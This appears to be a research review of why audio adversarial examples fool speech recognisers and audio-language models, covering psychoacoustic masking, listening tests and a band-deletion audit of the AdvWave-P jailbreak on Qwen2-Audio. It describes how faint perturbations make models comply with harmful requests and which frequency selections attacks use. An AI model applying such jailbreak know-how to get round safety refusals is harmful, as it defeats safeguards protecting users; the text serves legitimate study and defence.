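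In realistic image classifiers, how well interference between classes predicts an attack's side effects depends on how much the network compresses its representations. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output and correlated the predicted side effects of each attack on uninvolved classes with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. They computed it over successful attacks, so attacks could succeed even when interference explained very little about them. Compression can also arise during training. As they strengthened weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

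Neither study used sound. Faisal, Huy and colleagues found that single neurons in audio-language models respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition would predict, but they did not test any attacks. The theory suggests a difference between recognisers. Whisper's decoder chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using vectors with far fewer dimensions, so its token directions have to overlap. DeepSpeech chooses among only 28 symbols and has enough output dimensions to keep them separate, yet Carlini and Wagner's attacks on it succeeded every time. If superposition made those attacks possible, it must have occurred in the earlier layers, or in an output layer that used few of its dimensions. Researchers could test this by training recognisers that differ only in layer width and comparing how loud a perturbation must be to change each one's output.

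### The theories side by side

The theories overlap. Linearity describes how small changes add up, superposition may explain why models are sensitive to changes in certain directions, and non-robust features may explain why training would produce that sensitivity. Only linearity and the noise argument have had anything close to a direct test on speech.

| Theory | Prediction for audio | Test so far |
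| --- | --- | --- |
| Local linearity | One gradient step is enough, and random noise of equal level does little | Holds for spoiling transcripts. Failed for chosen phrases on DeepSpeech (Carlini and Wagner) |
| Non-robust features | A model trained on adversarial clips with the attacker's labels learns to recognise ordinary speech | No published test on audio found. Strong support on images, with known exceptions |
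| Fast-varying features | Removing fast variation makes attacks fail | Confirmed for digits, but only against attackers who ignored the filter (Pizarro and colleagues) |
| Errors in noise | Fewer errors in noise go with louder perturbations | Roughly true within four architectures, false between them (Pizzi and colleagues) |
| Superposition | Recognisers with more compressed layers need smaller perturbations | No published test on audio found. Strong support in toy models, partial in image classifiers |

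## Listening tests and the gap between human and machine hearing

These theories all concern the model, but an attack also depends on what people hear. One popular explanation, the mismatch account, is that recognisers use parts of the signal that people cannot hear, and the perturbation lies in those parts. Years of hearing research support the claim that a recording has room for a perturbation people will not hear. The account also claims that models are vulnerable because they use this inaudible content, but the best experiment on that question counts against this claim.

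### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

Even in a silent room, people can't hear sounds below a certain level. In the approximation that Qin and colleagues use, this threshold in quiet is about 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive. Other sounds raise the threshold. In frequency masking, a loud tone hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies while it lasts. In temporal masking, as *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) explains, a loud sound hides quieter ones at its own frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards and, much more weakly, just before it starts.

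MP3 compression relies on masking to decide which parts of a recording to throw away. Qin and colleagues compute a masking threshold for each moment and frequency as follows:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 ms at 16 kHz), find the level at each frequency, and set the loudest one to 96 dB.
2. Pick out the maskers. These are peaks above the threshold in quiet that are also the loudest sound within half a Bark. The Bark is a unit of pitch distance that divides the range of hearing into 24 bands.
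3. For each masker, work out how loud another sound could be at every other frequency without being heard.
4. Add up the power of these limits and of the threshold in quiet.

In the third step, a masker with level P at position b on the Bark scale hides any sound z Bark away whose level is below

T(z) = P − 6.025 − 0.275b + 27z, for z ≤ 0

T(z) = P − 6.025 − 0.275b − (27 − 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0)) · z, for z > 0

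An 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz (8.5 on the Bark scale) masks sounds of up to 72 dB at its own frequency, up to 59 dB one Bark higher (about 1,170 Hz), and up to 45 dB one Bark lower (about 850 Hz). Masking therefore extends further above a tone's frequency than below it.

A typical recogniser's front end has no such effect. Suppose the speech is only 40 dB at 1,170 Hz. A perturbation of 58 dB at that frequency is below the threshold, so people should not hear it, but it multiplies the power there by about 60. In Whisper's filter bank, 1,170 Hz is several bands above 1,000 Hz, so the increase shows up almost undiminished in the spectrogram that the model takes as input.

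The threshold only estimates what a listener will hear. It is based on an assumed playback level, but people set their own volume. It also treats each 128 ms window as a unit, so a loud vowel at the start of a window counts as masking noise in a pause at the end.

### Attacks that stay near the threshold

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to shape perturbations against Kaldi, a recogniser in which a neural network estimates the probability of each speech sound and a search then assembles the words. They varied how far the perturbation could exceed the threshold. The table gives their results for speech after 500 rounds of optimisation. A high error rate against the attacker's text means the attack failed, and the rate can exceed 100% because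 extra words count as errors.

| Permitted excess over the threshold | Word errors against the attacker's text | Mean excess in the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Most attacks failed when the perturbation had to stay close to the threshold, whereas this limit should have hindered them little if, as the mismatch account holds, Kaldi's weakness lay mainly in inaudible content. With a longer search of up to 5,000 rounds, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded even at the strictest setting. Working perturbations therefore exist near the threshold, but they are harder to find than louder ones. This is only mild evidence against the mismatch account, because the difficulty may arise simply from the perturbations having to be quieter. Even the strictest setting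 did not make them fully inaudible by the paper's own measure, since changing one frequency also affects its neighbours.

Qin and colleagues attacked a different recogniser, Lingvo, which produces text directly from the spectrogram. They penalised the perturbation for each decibel above the masking threshold, and in the final stage they dropped the limit ε. The perturbation could then be strong wherever the speech was strong enough to mask it. A penalty discourages audible changes but doesn't rule them out, so only listeners could show whether the perturbation was inaudible.

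### What the listeners were asked

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who got questions with obvious answers wrong. Each person wore headphones, made 20 comparisons, and could replay the clips. The researchers asked one of three questions and included Carlini and Wagner's older attack for comparison. The last column of the table is an estimate of how often people actually heard the masked perturbation, assuming that a listener either hears it or answers as if it were absent.

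| Question and answer counted | No perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack | Masked perturbation heard (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there any background noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% | 5% |
| Which of two clips is more natural? (the clean one) | 50%, by chance | 82% | 66% | 32% |
| Are the two clips identical? (no) | 15% | 76% | 24% | 11% |

Masking clearly made the perturbations harder to hear. By the same estimate, people heard the older ones between 58% and 72% of the time. How noticeable the new ones are depends on the listening task. Someone who hears a single clip has almost no chance of noticing them, but when listeners can compare the clip with the original and must choose, they pick the right one two times out of three. People also got slightly better with practice, by about 3% in the second half of the test.

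Qin and colleagues base their claim mainly on the first question, where the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. If listeners and conditions were evenly divided, each figure comes from about 170 answers, and the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about 12 points. The claim also applies only to files fed directly into the recogniser. Listeners reported noise in 83% of answers for the masked perturbations that still worked in simulated rooms, compared with 6% for clean clips.

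Schönherr and colleagues tested whether people could still understand speech after it had been perturbed. In a soundproofed room, 22 non-native English speakers transcribed original and altered clips. They got 12.59% of words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered clips, and nobody made out the attacker's sentence. This shows that the perturbation did not make the words harder to understand, but it doesn't show that listeners couldn't hear it. In a separate test, 30 listeners (27 after exclusions) rated sound quality from 0 to 100 with the original as a reference. They usually rated the altered clips lower than the original, but higher than clips made without hearing thresholds. The exception was one recording of birdsong, where many listeners gave the altered versions about the same score as the original.

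Alzantot and colleagues, whose attack produced the chosen label in 87% of attempts, tested whether people still recognised a single spoken word. Their 23 participants labelled successful adversarial clips 1,500 times. They chose the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time, and something else 9.4% of the time. The paper describes the 89% as not affected by the noise, but participants could have heard plenty of noise and still recognised "yes". It also reports no results for clean clips, so we cannot tell how many of the other answers were ordinary mishearings.

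*SirenAttack* (2019) includes the comparison with clean clips that Alzantot and colleagues' study lacks, and uses the same collection of spoken commands. Its listeners recognised 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the adversarial ones. This suggests that many of the errors in Alzantot and colleagues' study would have occurred even with clean clips, although the two studies used different attacks and listeners. Yet 38.5% of *SirenAttack*'s participants found the adversarial clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy, so listeners can recognise the words and still hear the perturbation.

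*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) sets an even lower standard. For each clip, 25 listeners were told that it contained hidden speech and asked to pick the phrase from a list of eight. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the examples are almost unnoticeable, but the test shows only that people could not make out the phrase. According to Qin and colleagues, one of the paper's perturbations was louder than the original audio.

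### Why later studies distrust these tests

Many papers report only a decibel figure for the perturbation and assume that people will not notice it if the figure is low. Vadillo and Santana (2020) examined that assumption with listeners in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*. There were 36 listeners, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a news summary from SoS-VO. On their listening page, which has the same title as the paper, Vadillo and Santana write that earlier work treats anything below −32 dB as acceptable, and that people easily detect perturbations at such levels. One clip on the page scores −35 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB by a measure they propose. Their approach accounts for where in a recording a perturbation is most noticeable, but they told the University of the Basque Country that finding a formula that models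 hearing "remains open".

How to measure whether a perturbed clip sounds like the original was still an open question in 2025. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) collected ratings of 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed music clips, with at least five volunteers per pair, and used them to check existing measures of audio similarity. It concludes that the field needs a measure that agrees better with human judgement. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) argues that, in attacks on speaker recognition, neither signal-to-noise ratios nor norms, which measure the size of a perturbation, match human judgement well enough.

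Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, argue that nobody can verify imperceptibility, because a proper test would have to cover every combination of equipment, volume, background noise, hearing ability and training. The researchers found that even with fixed equipment, what they could hear changed with the volume and how hard they concentrated. The listening test in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) had more basic problems. Its listeners were 25 colleagues and friends, and the survey's audio player showed them a picture of each waveform.

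Travers and colleagues suggest judging a clip by its plausibility, meaning whether someone trained to spot abnormal recordings would believe that it came from an ordinary source, such as a noisy phone line. They gave online workers minimal training and played them clips from an attack that hides commands in songs, which the workers called abnormal in 93.7% of cases. This result is weak evidence about Qin and colleagues' masked speech, which is much subtler. Travers and colleagues also made perturbations that were larger than those of earlier attacks, and listeners found them at least as plausible. Attackers impose the requirement of inaudibility on themselves, and an audible perturbation can still work.

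### Taking the inaudible content away

Schönherr and colleagues suggested in 2018 that training a recogniser on MP3-encoded speech would only move its weakness into the audible range. By contrast, if models are vulnerable because they use inaudible content, removing that content should make attacks fail. In 2021, Eisenhofer and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, ran a closely related experiment with Dompteur, a modified version of Kaldi.

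Dompteur zeroes every spectral value at or below the masking threshold plus a margin Φ. At Φ = 0, this removes only what people supposedly cannot hear, while higher settings also remove some audible sound. Dompteur also discards frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recogniser from scratch on the filtered speech.

They first checked whether an ordinary recogniser uses inaudible content. Unmodified Kaldi got 5.90% of words wrong on normal recordings and 8.74% after the masking filter had removed what people cannot hear. They take this as evidence that Kaldi relies on that content. It may, but Kaldi had also not been trained on spectra with the artificial gaps the filter leaves, and these alone could have caused the extra errors. A version trained on speech with the same gaps got 6.50% of words wrong, so a recogniser can do nearly as well without the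 inaudible content, and any non-robust features in that content add little to accuracy.

Eisenhofer and colleagues used a white-box, adaptive attack on 50 recordings of about five seconds each, with one short target sentence. The last column of the table gives the average number of decibels by which the speech exceeds the perturbation, measured in 16 ms slices and counting only successful attacks. A lower number means a noisier clip.

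| Recogniser | Word errors on ordinary speech | Successful attacks out of 50 | Speech level above perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 5.90% | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 5.90% | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 | −15.6 dB |
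| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 | none succeeded |

The row for Φ = 0 matters most for the mismatch account, because all 50 attacks still succeeded even though the filter had removed the inaudible content and the model had never trained on it. The attacks needed perturbations only 2.4 dB louder, relative to the speech, than unrestricted attacks on ordinary Kaldi did. When the starting clip was music, the successful perturbations were about 3 dB quieter than those against Kaldi. Inaudible content therefore isn't necessary for the vulnerability. The filter prevented attackers from hiding the perturbation there, as Schönherr and colleagues had predicted.

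Attacks became rare only when the filter also removed sounds well above the threshold, so the protection at Φ = 12 or 14 dB cannot come from removing inaudible content alone. The protection may also be weaker than it looks. The attack follows gradients, and the gradient was zero for every part of the spectrum that the filter had removed. The gradients therefore could not show that making such a part louder would get it past the filter and change the output. A different search might do better, and Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that other recordings or new attack strategies could still succeed.

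The paper's headline result, that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, needs similar caution because it compares the masked attacks on Kaldi with the attacks at Φ = 12 dB, of which only two succeeded. Dompteur clearly does force attackers to add more noise, since the noise rises steadily from one setting to the next, but the exact size of the increase means little.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 355 people online to rate the sound quality of clips from 0 to 100. Each set of clips contained the original, a masked attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12 dB, and a deliberately noisier version. The ratings differed strongly across the six versions, and the researchers conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly audible. But their main statistical test covers all six versions together, including the original and the deliberately noisier one,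 so it would probably have given a significant result whatever people thought of the attacks at Φ = 0.

The frequency filter of Pizarro and colleagues stopped many attacks that did not account for it. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested frequency filtering against an attacker who could adapt to it. They switched off the masking filter and removed different ranges of low and high frequencies, and the attacker adapted by using the frequencies that remained. With only 500 to 7,000 Hz left, all 20 attacks succeeded. With only 300 to 3,000 Hz left, 11 of 20 did, and the perturbations were about as loud as before.

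### Sounds that only a network recognises

The mismatch account assumes that models pick up more than people do. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that models also miss a great deal. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. To make one for a network, the researchers recorded the network's internal values at one stage while it processed a spoken word. They then adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same values at that stage. All later stages matched too, so the network identified the same word in both sounds.

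They did this for two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 793 options. Twenty people did the same task. When the researchers matched an early stage, people could often still recognise the word. When they matched a late stage, recognition dropped sharply, and the sounds were much like noise. By the late stage, the networks had discarded information that people need to recognise a word.

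With adversarial examples, two clips sound alike to people but the model treats them differently. Metamers are the reverse, and they show that the gap between people and networks extends beyond faint details. People can easily hear the difference between a spoken word and a burst of noise, so no masking threshold could explain why a model treats the two alike.

The results from Feather and colleagues also suggest that a recogniser would transcribe many recordings as a given sentence even though no person would hear that sentence in them. An attacker may therefore have many signals to choose from, and needs only one that is close to the original clip. This remains a conjecture for speech recognisers, because Feather and colleagues tested networks that choose single words and did not test whole sentences.

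Some of their results are also a reason not to treat metamers and adversarial examples as one problem. Adversarial training made most networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, while training on random noise of the same size did not. But among the adversarially trained auditory networks, those that best resisted attacks did not have noticeably more recognisable metamers, so a recogniser could become harder to attack without coming any closer to human hearing.

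### Why one sentence and not another

Masking explains well why people miss a perturbation, but not why the speech recognizer outputs a particular sentence. The masking threshold depends only on the original recording, so it is the same whether the attacker wants the clip about the big table transcribed as Dickens, a shopping order or silence.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compares a single perturbation, designed to spoil the transcripts of many different recordings, with random noise of the same peak level. At one such level, the perturbation spoiled 65% of the transcripts and the noise spoiled far fewer, so the effect must come from the perturbation's pattern rather than its level.

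In Schönherr and colleagues' transcription test, some clips contained only the perturbation, with the original speech removed. None of the 22 listeners recognised any speech in these clips, although Kaldi had transcribed the complete recordings as exactly the sentence the attackers wanted. This makes it unlikely that the perturbation is a faint voice speaking the attacker's sentence, drowned out by the original speech.

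## Experiments that remove parts of the perturbation

A perturbation's effect could come from one identifiable part of it, such as a narrow range of frequencies, even if the perturbation is not a faint voice. An engineer could then try to filter that range out, and a researcher would know where to look for the pattern the model responds to. The obvious test is to delete part of the perturbation and see whether the attack still works. The test is easy to run, but its result is hard to interpret because a deletion changes several things at once.

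### Deleting one band, or keeping only one

The experimenter needs the clean recording x and the perturbation δ as separate signals. The test then has four steps:

1. Apply a short-time Fourier transform (STFT) to δ, which splits it into frequency components in short, overlapping frames.
2. Set the components in one frequency band to zero, or set everything outside that band to zero.
3. Turn the result back into a waveform and add it to the untouched recording.
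4. Give the new recording to the model, and repeat with many recordings to get a success rate.

If m_k is a mask with the value 0 inside band k and 1 elsewhere, the recording after a deletion is

x + ISTFT(STFT(δ) · m_k)

where ISTFT is the inverse transform. Chen and colleagues used this method to audit one audio jailbreak, an attack that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Writing A for the success rate, they measure each band in two ways:

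necessity of band k = A(all of δ) − A(δ without band k)

loss when only band k remains = A(all of δ) − A(band k alone)

A band is necessary if the first number is large and sufficient if the second is small. Either number can mislead on its own, so both are needed. If two bands can each produce the whole effect alone, deleting one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant even though either is sufficient. If the attack works only when both bands are present, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

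### Eight bands of one jailbreak

The audit concerns AdvWave-P, an attack that adds a faint perturbation to a whole spoken request to make the model comply. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ALMGuard*, a paper mainly about a defence. Chen and colleagues used AdvWave-P to reach their 76.7% success rate on 520 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify which responses counted as successes. To check its accuracy, one researcher labelled 220 responses without knowing which condition they came from. Among the 120 responses to fully perturbed audio, GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of 99 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 of 21 refusals or failures. Correcting for these errors gives a true success rate of about 87%. The researchers did not correct the rates after deletions, because GPT-4o-mini's error rates may differ for those responses,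 so the figures below are uncorrected.

Chen and colleagues first divided the frequencies up to 8 kHz into eight bands of equal width on the mel scale, which makes the higher bands wider in hertz. The bands are defined on a grid of 80 steps, which leaves small gaps between them.

| Band deleted from δ | Share of δ's energy | Success rate after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–344 Hz | 10.0% | 24% |
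| 382–725 Hz | 8.9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7.2% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10.1% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 10.5% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 14.6% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 14.7% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24.2% | 5% |

Deleting the top band, above 5.6 kHz, cut the jailbreak's success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%. From this result alone, one might conclude that the jailbreak is located in that band.

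The other rows are evidence against this. Deleting even the least important band lowered the success rate by 48 points, and the eight drops add up to about 500 points, although the rate was only 77 percent to begin with. The effect is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from the bands. A typical successful attack failed in six or seven of the eight deletions, so it needed nearly all of its bands at once.

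The results for keeping bands agree. No single band on its own achieved more than 2%. When the researchers put bands back one after another, using 50 of the requests, the success rate was 8% with six bands, 28% with seven and 80% with all eight. (The paper describes the order as least important first. But 28% is also the rate in a sample of 50 after deleting only the least important band, so the order was probably the reverse.)

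Energy explains most of the ranking. If we rank the bands by energy and again by necessity, the two lists differ only in two swaps between neighbours. Spearman's rank correlation, where d is the difference between a band's two ranks and n = 8, is therefore

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/504 = 0.95

The top band has the most energy largely because it is the widest, covering about 30% of the frequency range. Per hertz, the perturbation is nearly three times as strong in the lowest band as in the top one. The table therefore mostly shows that deleting more of the perturbation does more damage, and it is poor evidence that Qwen2-Audio is especially sensitive to high frequencies. A ranking computed from gradients, which takes much less computation than making and testing all the deletions, agreed with the deletion ranking even more closely (ρ = 0.97).

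### Other ways to cut the spectrum

If the ranking depends on how the researchers drew the bands, drawing them differently should change it. Chen and colleagues tried eight bands, each 1 kHz wide, and deleting any one left a success rate of at most 30%. When they instead used eight bands of equal energy, deleting any one left a success rate between 7% and 16%. Both tests used a different judge model, Llama 3, from the table above, so small differences from the table are not meaningful.

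The equal-energy bands are the fairer comparison, since each deletion removes an eighth of the energy. With 520 requests, the sampling error on a rate near 10% is only about 1.3 points, so the spread from 7% to 16% is probably real and the bands are probably not equally important. But deleting any one of them had a large effect, which is the opposite of what we would expect if one band were privileged.

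Another experiment divided the perturbation into sixteen bands of roughly equal energy. Deleting the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz, near the top of the frequency range, reduced the success rate the most, to 10%, although that band held only 6.5% of the energy. The band from 764 to 1,117 Hz in the table held slightly more energy, 7.2%, but deleting it left a success rate of 29%, so energy alone does not account for the difference.

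One possible reason is that speech is weak near 8 kHz, so the perturbation may dominate that part of the spectrogram, and deleting it would then change the logarithmic values a lot. Another is that the model is more sensitive there. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a control that deletes the same amount of energy from random places at this finer resolution, which they did not run. They call the result unresolved, which seems right.

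Another control deleted random continuous stretches covering half of the 80 grid steps. Across 20 random placements, tested on 50 requests, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on average, compared with 5% when only the top band was deleted. This comparison cannot show whether it matters which part is deleted, because both deletions destroyed nearly every attack.

### How far a deletion moves the perturbation

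Deleting a band also leaves a solid gap in the spectrum, and the gap itself might make attacks fail. To test this, Chen and colleagues instead deleted scattered frequency components that matched each band in number and total energy. They made 20 random selections per band and used all 520 requests. Deleting the solid band reduced attack success more than scattered deletion in every case. The difference was largest at low frequencies and shrank towards the highest ones, where both kinds of deletion left almost no successful attacks.

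So the shape of a deletion matters, at least at low frequencies. The control does not show why, because deleting a solid band, unlike scattered deletion, both leaves a gap and removes everything from one place. At high frequencies, scattered deletions reduced the attack's success about as much as deleting the band. This further weakens the case for the top band's importance, although success rates that low could hide a difference.

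The researchers also tried making the whole perturbation quieter, by just enough to lose as much energy as a deletion would remove. This sounds like a well-matched control, but it changes δ much less. Suppose a band holds a share e of the energy. The energy of a signal is its squared length, if we treat its samples as the coordinates of a point, so deleting the band moves δ by √e of its length. Rescaling multiplies δ by √(1 − e), which removes the same energy but moves δ by only 1 − √(1 − e) of its length. For a band with one eighth of the energy:

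deletion: √(1/8) ≈ 0.35

rescaling: 1 − √(7/8) ≈ 0.065

The deletion moves the perturbation δ more than five times as far as the rescaling does. It also changes δ's direction by about 21 degrees, whereas rescaling leaves the direction unchanged. To move δ by 0.35 of its length through rescaling alone, the researchers would have had to make it 3.8 dB quieter.

With rescaling, the success rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Chen and colleagues treat this only as a check that the attack tolerates small changes in loudness, because rescaling and deleting a band differ so much in size. But the result also bears on the linear theory of adversarial examples. In a strictly linear model, deleting one of eight bands removes, on average, an eighth of the perturbation's effect on the output, the same as shrinking the whole perturbation by 12.5%. The strongest rescaling in the audit shrank it by 13% and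 barely reduced the attack's success, while deleting one band stopped most attacks. A linear model could produce both results only if nearly every band contributed almost exactly the same amount, and that amount was only just enough to matter.

The logarithm in the front end is a more likely explanation. When the speech is nearly silent, with a magnitude of 0.01, and the perturbation has a magnitude of 0.1, deleting the perturbation lowers the log power by about 4.6. Shrinking the perturbation by 13% lowers the log power by only about 0.3. Deletion therefore changes the spectrogram the model receives much more than rescaling does. Nobody has tested this explanation on the audit's recordings, but comparing the altered spectrograms would be an easy first step.

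### What a new perturbation can do without

Deleting a frequency band from a finished perturbation tests whether that perturbation still works without the band. An attacker who knew the band was unavailable would have computed a different δ, so the test doesn't show whether an attack could have succeeded without that band. Similarly, frequency filters on speech recognisers were much less effective against attackers who adapted to them.

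Chen and colleagues ran a small pilot of this kind with 20 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. They had chosen requests on which the original attack succeeded, and they computed new perturbations that could use only certain frequencies:

| Frequencies available to the attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All | 95% |
| 764–1,117 Hz, the least important band | 0% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz, the most important band | 25% |
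| Both of these bands | 40% |
| Random selections of about half the components | 86% on average |

Across 20 random selections, the rate ranged from 75% to 95%. Half the spectrum is therefore nearly enough for these requests, and which half does not seem to matter much as long as the frequencies are spread out. The attack can work with fewer bands, even though the original perturbations needed almost all of theirs.

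The results for the two narrower bands are less informative. With 20 requests, 25% means five successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, and the difference between 25% and 40% could easily be chance. The top band is also much narrower than half the spectrum, so its poor result may be due more to its width than to its position in the spectrum.

### Looking for the effect inside the model

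Chen and colleagues also asked whether the bands that mattered most to the attack moved the model's internal vectors most. For every deletion and every layer of the language model, they averaged the vectors over the audio positions and measured how far this average was from its value in the full attack. They compared this distance with each band's necessity.

Across the eight bands, the correlation was 0.57 at the output of the projector, which feeds the audio into the language model, and 0.88 at layer 30 of 32. This increase does not establish that the jailbreak takes shape in the later layers. Bands with more energy both move the internal values further and matter more, so energy alone could produce the correlation. Eight bands are also few, and leaving one out changed the result noticeably. Random curves with the same smoothness across layers often rose as steeply (p = 0.18).

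A second analysis separated energy from distance. It used the 399 requests on which the full attack had succeeded and fitted, at each layer ℓ,

logit P(deletion stops the attack) = α + β_ℓ · log E + γ_ℓ · D_ℓ + u

Here E is the energy removed, D_ℓ is the normalised distance that the internal values moved, and u accounts for some requests being easier to disrupt than others. The coefficient γ_ℓ measures how much D_ℓ adds once E is known. It was positive at every layer, including 0.63 at the projector and 0.93 at layer 30. Each additional unit of D_ℓ multiplied the odds that the attack failed by about 1.9 at the projector and 2.5 at layer 30. The two coefficients differed by 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.51.

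This is better evidence than the raw correlation, but the coefficient may not rise steadily with depth between the two endpoints. The paper reports a mean of 0.52 for the late layers, which is below the value at the projector. The association also does not show that the change at layer 30 causes anything, because whatever makes an attack fail could also change the internal values there.

The researchers used activation patching to test for a cause. They ran the model on a recording with one band deleted and, at a single layer, replaced the internal values for the audio with those from the full attack. If the band's effect formed at some layer, patching at that layer or any later one should restore the jailbreak. Instead, patching restored 83% of attacks at the projector, 33% at layer 12 and none from layer 18 to layer 30. A control band gave a similar pattern, so even the early restoration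 was not specific to the band that mattered.

By layer 18, the positions after the audio, where the model forms its answer, have already taken in information from the damaged audio at every earlier layer, so replacing the audio's values there is too late to remove it. The result therefore doesn't show that the early layers contain the jailbreak. The test also used only 12 recordings, so even zero restorations are compatible with a true restoration rate of up to 26%. Chen and colleagues attribute the null result to the test's design and suggest replacing the values at many layers at once.

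### How far the audit generalises

The researchers repeated the deletions on a second model, LLaMA-Omni, but learned little from it. That model complied with 41% of the clean harmful requests, and the attack raised this only to 61%. This left little room for deletions to lower compliance, so the researchers could not distinguish the effect of any of the 13 bands tested from zero. Perturbations made for either model also failed to transfer to the other, so there was no shared pattern to compare.

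Some results were stable within Qwen2-Audio. On the 70 JailbreakBench requests where the attack had succeeded, the most and least important bands were the same as in the main test. They were also the same in two further collections, but the researchers had selected those requests for their large deletion effects, so these results are not independent confirmation. The distribution of energy also stayed much the same when the attack's search started from different random points. For all 20 requests in that test, the top band held the largest share, about 21% on average.

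Other checks are less reassuring. When the model sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, the full attack's success rate varied between 56% and 75%. In a sample of 50 requests, a stricter judge counted 64% as successful and the main judge counted 76%, though the two agreed closely about the effects of deletions. For attacks made with a perturbation limit of 0.005, the success rate fell from 84% during the search to 32% when the researchers ran the model afresh. With a limit of 0.02, it fell from 76% to 40%. The researchers could not identify the reasons for these drops. All the findings therefore rest on one attack, one model and one limit, 0.01.

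The deletions are also not a defence. Deleting the band below 344 Hz from δ reduced the attack's success rate to 24%, but a real filter receives speech and perturbation mixed together, so it would also remove the low frequencies of the voice. Chen and colleagues did not measure how that would affect ordinary use, and they do not recommend such a filter.

### Earlier claims about important bands

Several earlier papers single out certain frequencies, but most were written for a different purpose than the audit, so they don't necessarily disagree with it or with one another, even where they seem to.

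Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, wanted a jailbreak perturbation that leaves the model able to transcribe ordinary speech. They rank mel bands by a ratio of two gradients:

score(k) = sensitivity of the jailbreak to band k / sensitivity of transcription to band k

A band can have a high score because the jailbreak depends on it, or only because transcription does not. Suppose one band has sensitivities of 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.9 for transcription, and another has 0.3 and 0.1. The second band's score is three times as high, although the jailbreak depends on it only a third as much. The score is therefore useful for choosing where to put a perturbation, but of little use for determining which parts of an existing one are necessary.

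Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 88% across four audio-language models, but success did not rise steadily as the perturbation covered more bands. An attacker with the full spectrum can always leave some of it unused, so extra bands can't weaken the strongest possible attack. The loss must come from the search, or from how well a perturbation built on one set of requests works on new ones. The selected bands also differed between the four models, although all four use the same Whisper encoder, so the score does not measure a fixed property of how that encoder processes sound.

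Jin and colleagues use almost the same ratio for the opposite purpose. Their defence adds its own perturbation to incoming audio to push the model towards refusing, and the ratio helps them choose where to add it without harming speech recognition. Across four models, the defence reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks to 4.6%. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes this as a discovery that the models rely on specific mel bands for safety judgements. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because a gradient ratio identifies places where a small change has a useful effect, and a defence that works there does not show that the model normally bases its refusals on those bands.

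Chen and colleagues tested both selections on AdvWave-P. They first suppressed about 10% of the perturbation's energy, in the frequencies that Jin and colleagues had chosen, and the attack still succeeded 15% of the time. When they instead suppressed random selections with the same bandwidth and energy, it succeeded 17% of the time on average over twenty selections (range 15.0% to 18.7%). To test the selection rule of Wang and colleagues, they computed new perturbations within the frequencies it chose. These succeeded on 15 of 20 requests (75%), which was at the bottom of the range for random selections. Neither selection clearly differed from chance. But neither test measured what the selection was designed to do, so the results don't refute either paper.

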